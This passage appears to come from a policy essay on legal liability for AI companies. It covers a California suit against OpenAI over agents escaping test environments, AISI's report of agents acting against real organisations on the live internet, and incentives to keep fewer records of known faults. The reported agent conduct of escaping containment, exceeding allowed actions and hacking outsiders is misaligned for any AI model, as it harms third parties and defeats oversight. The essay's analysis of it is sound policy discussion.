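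California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which means interference with rights the whole community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped their test environment.

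In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

OpenAI has some support on that last point. The complaint criticises it for removing protections from models during experiments, but testers often have to do that to measure what a model can do, as AISI did with Astra. AISI also disclosed an escape from its own testing, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge. The better question for the court is whether OpenAI contained its tests properly after seeing warning signs.

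California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants a court order to end the alleged practices, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests every later model. The case is still pending.

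### Stronger objectors or thinner files

Outside authority should help people inside a company who object to a launch. Suppose the invented voice assistant still imitates a radio presenter and the product lead wants to go ahead. The failure is far too small for SB 53 to cover. But if the company's help page promises that the assistant can't copy real voices, the tester can take the recording to the legal department and show that the promise is false. A lawyer who knows consumer law will probably take the objection seriously, even if the product lead has stopped listening.

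But the threat of lawsuits may also lead company lawyers to advise staff to write less down. The messages about Meta's AI companions became public because New Mexico sued, and executives at other companies have probably noticed. If staff discuss a risk only by phone, investigators will have no written record of it, and neither will engineers who later work on the system.

A rough calculation shows how strong this temptation is. Suppose a critical fault has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the company $500 million in damages, or $700 million if a document proves that the company knew. If the company won't repair the fault either way, recording it adds $2 million to the expected cost. With a $1 million fine for a missing record and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, leaving it unrecorded adds only $100,000, so a selfish company keeps quiet. But if recording the fault leads to a repair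 that halves the chance of disaster, the expected cost is $3.5 million with the document and $5 million without it, before the cost of the repair. Liability therefore mainly discourages a company from recording the faults it doesn't intend to fix, which are the ones outsiders most need to know about.

There is some evidence that companies choose their words with outsiders in mind. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He considers the framework weaker and without any binding provisions on internal use, while Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic also wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, then walked the letter back.

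However, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in its August Risk Report that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, which was an embarrassing admission. According to California's figures, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third or fewer of the more than 80 incidents it knew of, but investigators did obtain the total from the company. They also allege that it answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages.

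If a law punishes companies only for what they wrote down, they will write less down. On balance, that is a reason to design the rules better rather than to leave outsiders without power. Lawmakers could instead require a record of every critical finding and of who accepted it, and make a missing record worse for the company than an embarrassing one. They could also protect candour, as US aviation does. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it.

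Such a rule would suit a tester's report of an honest mistake, but it should not protect an executive who read the report and launched anyway. An outside auditor could find those cases by asking the company for the findings it had decided not to fix.
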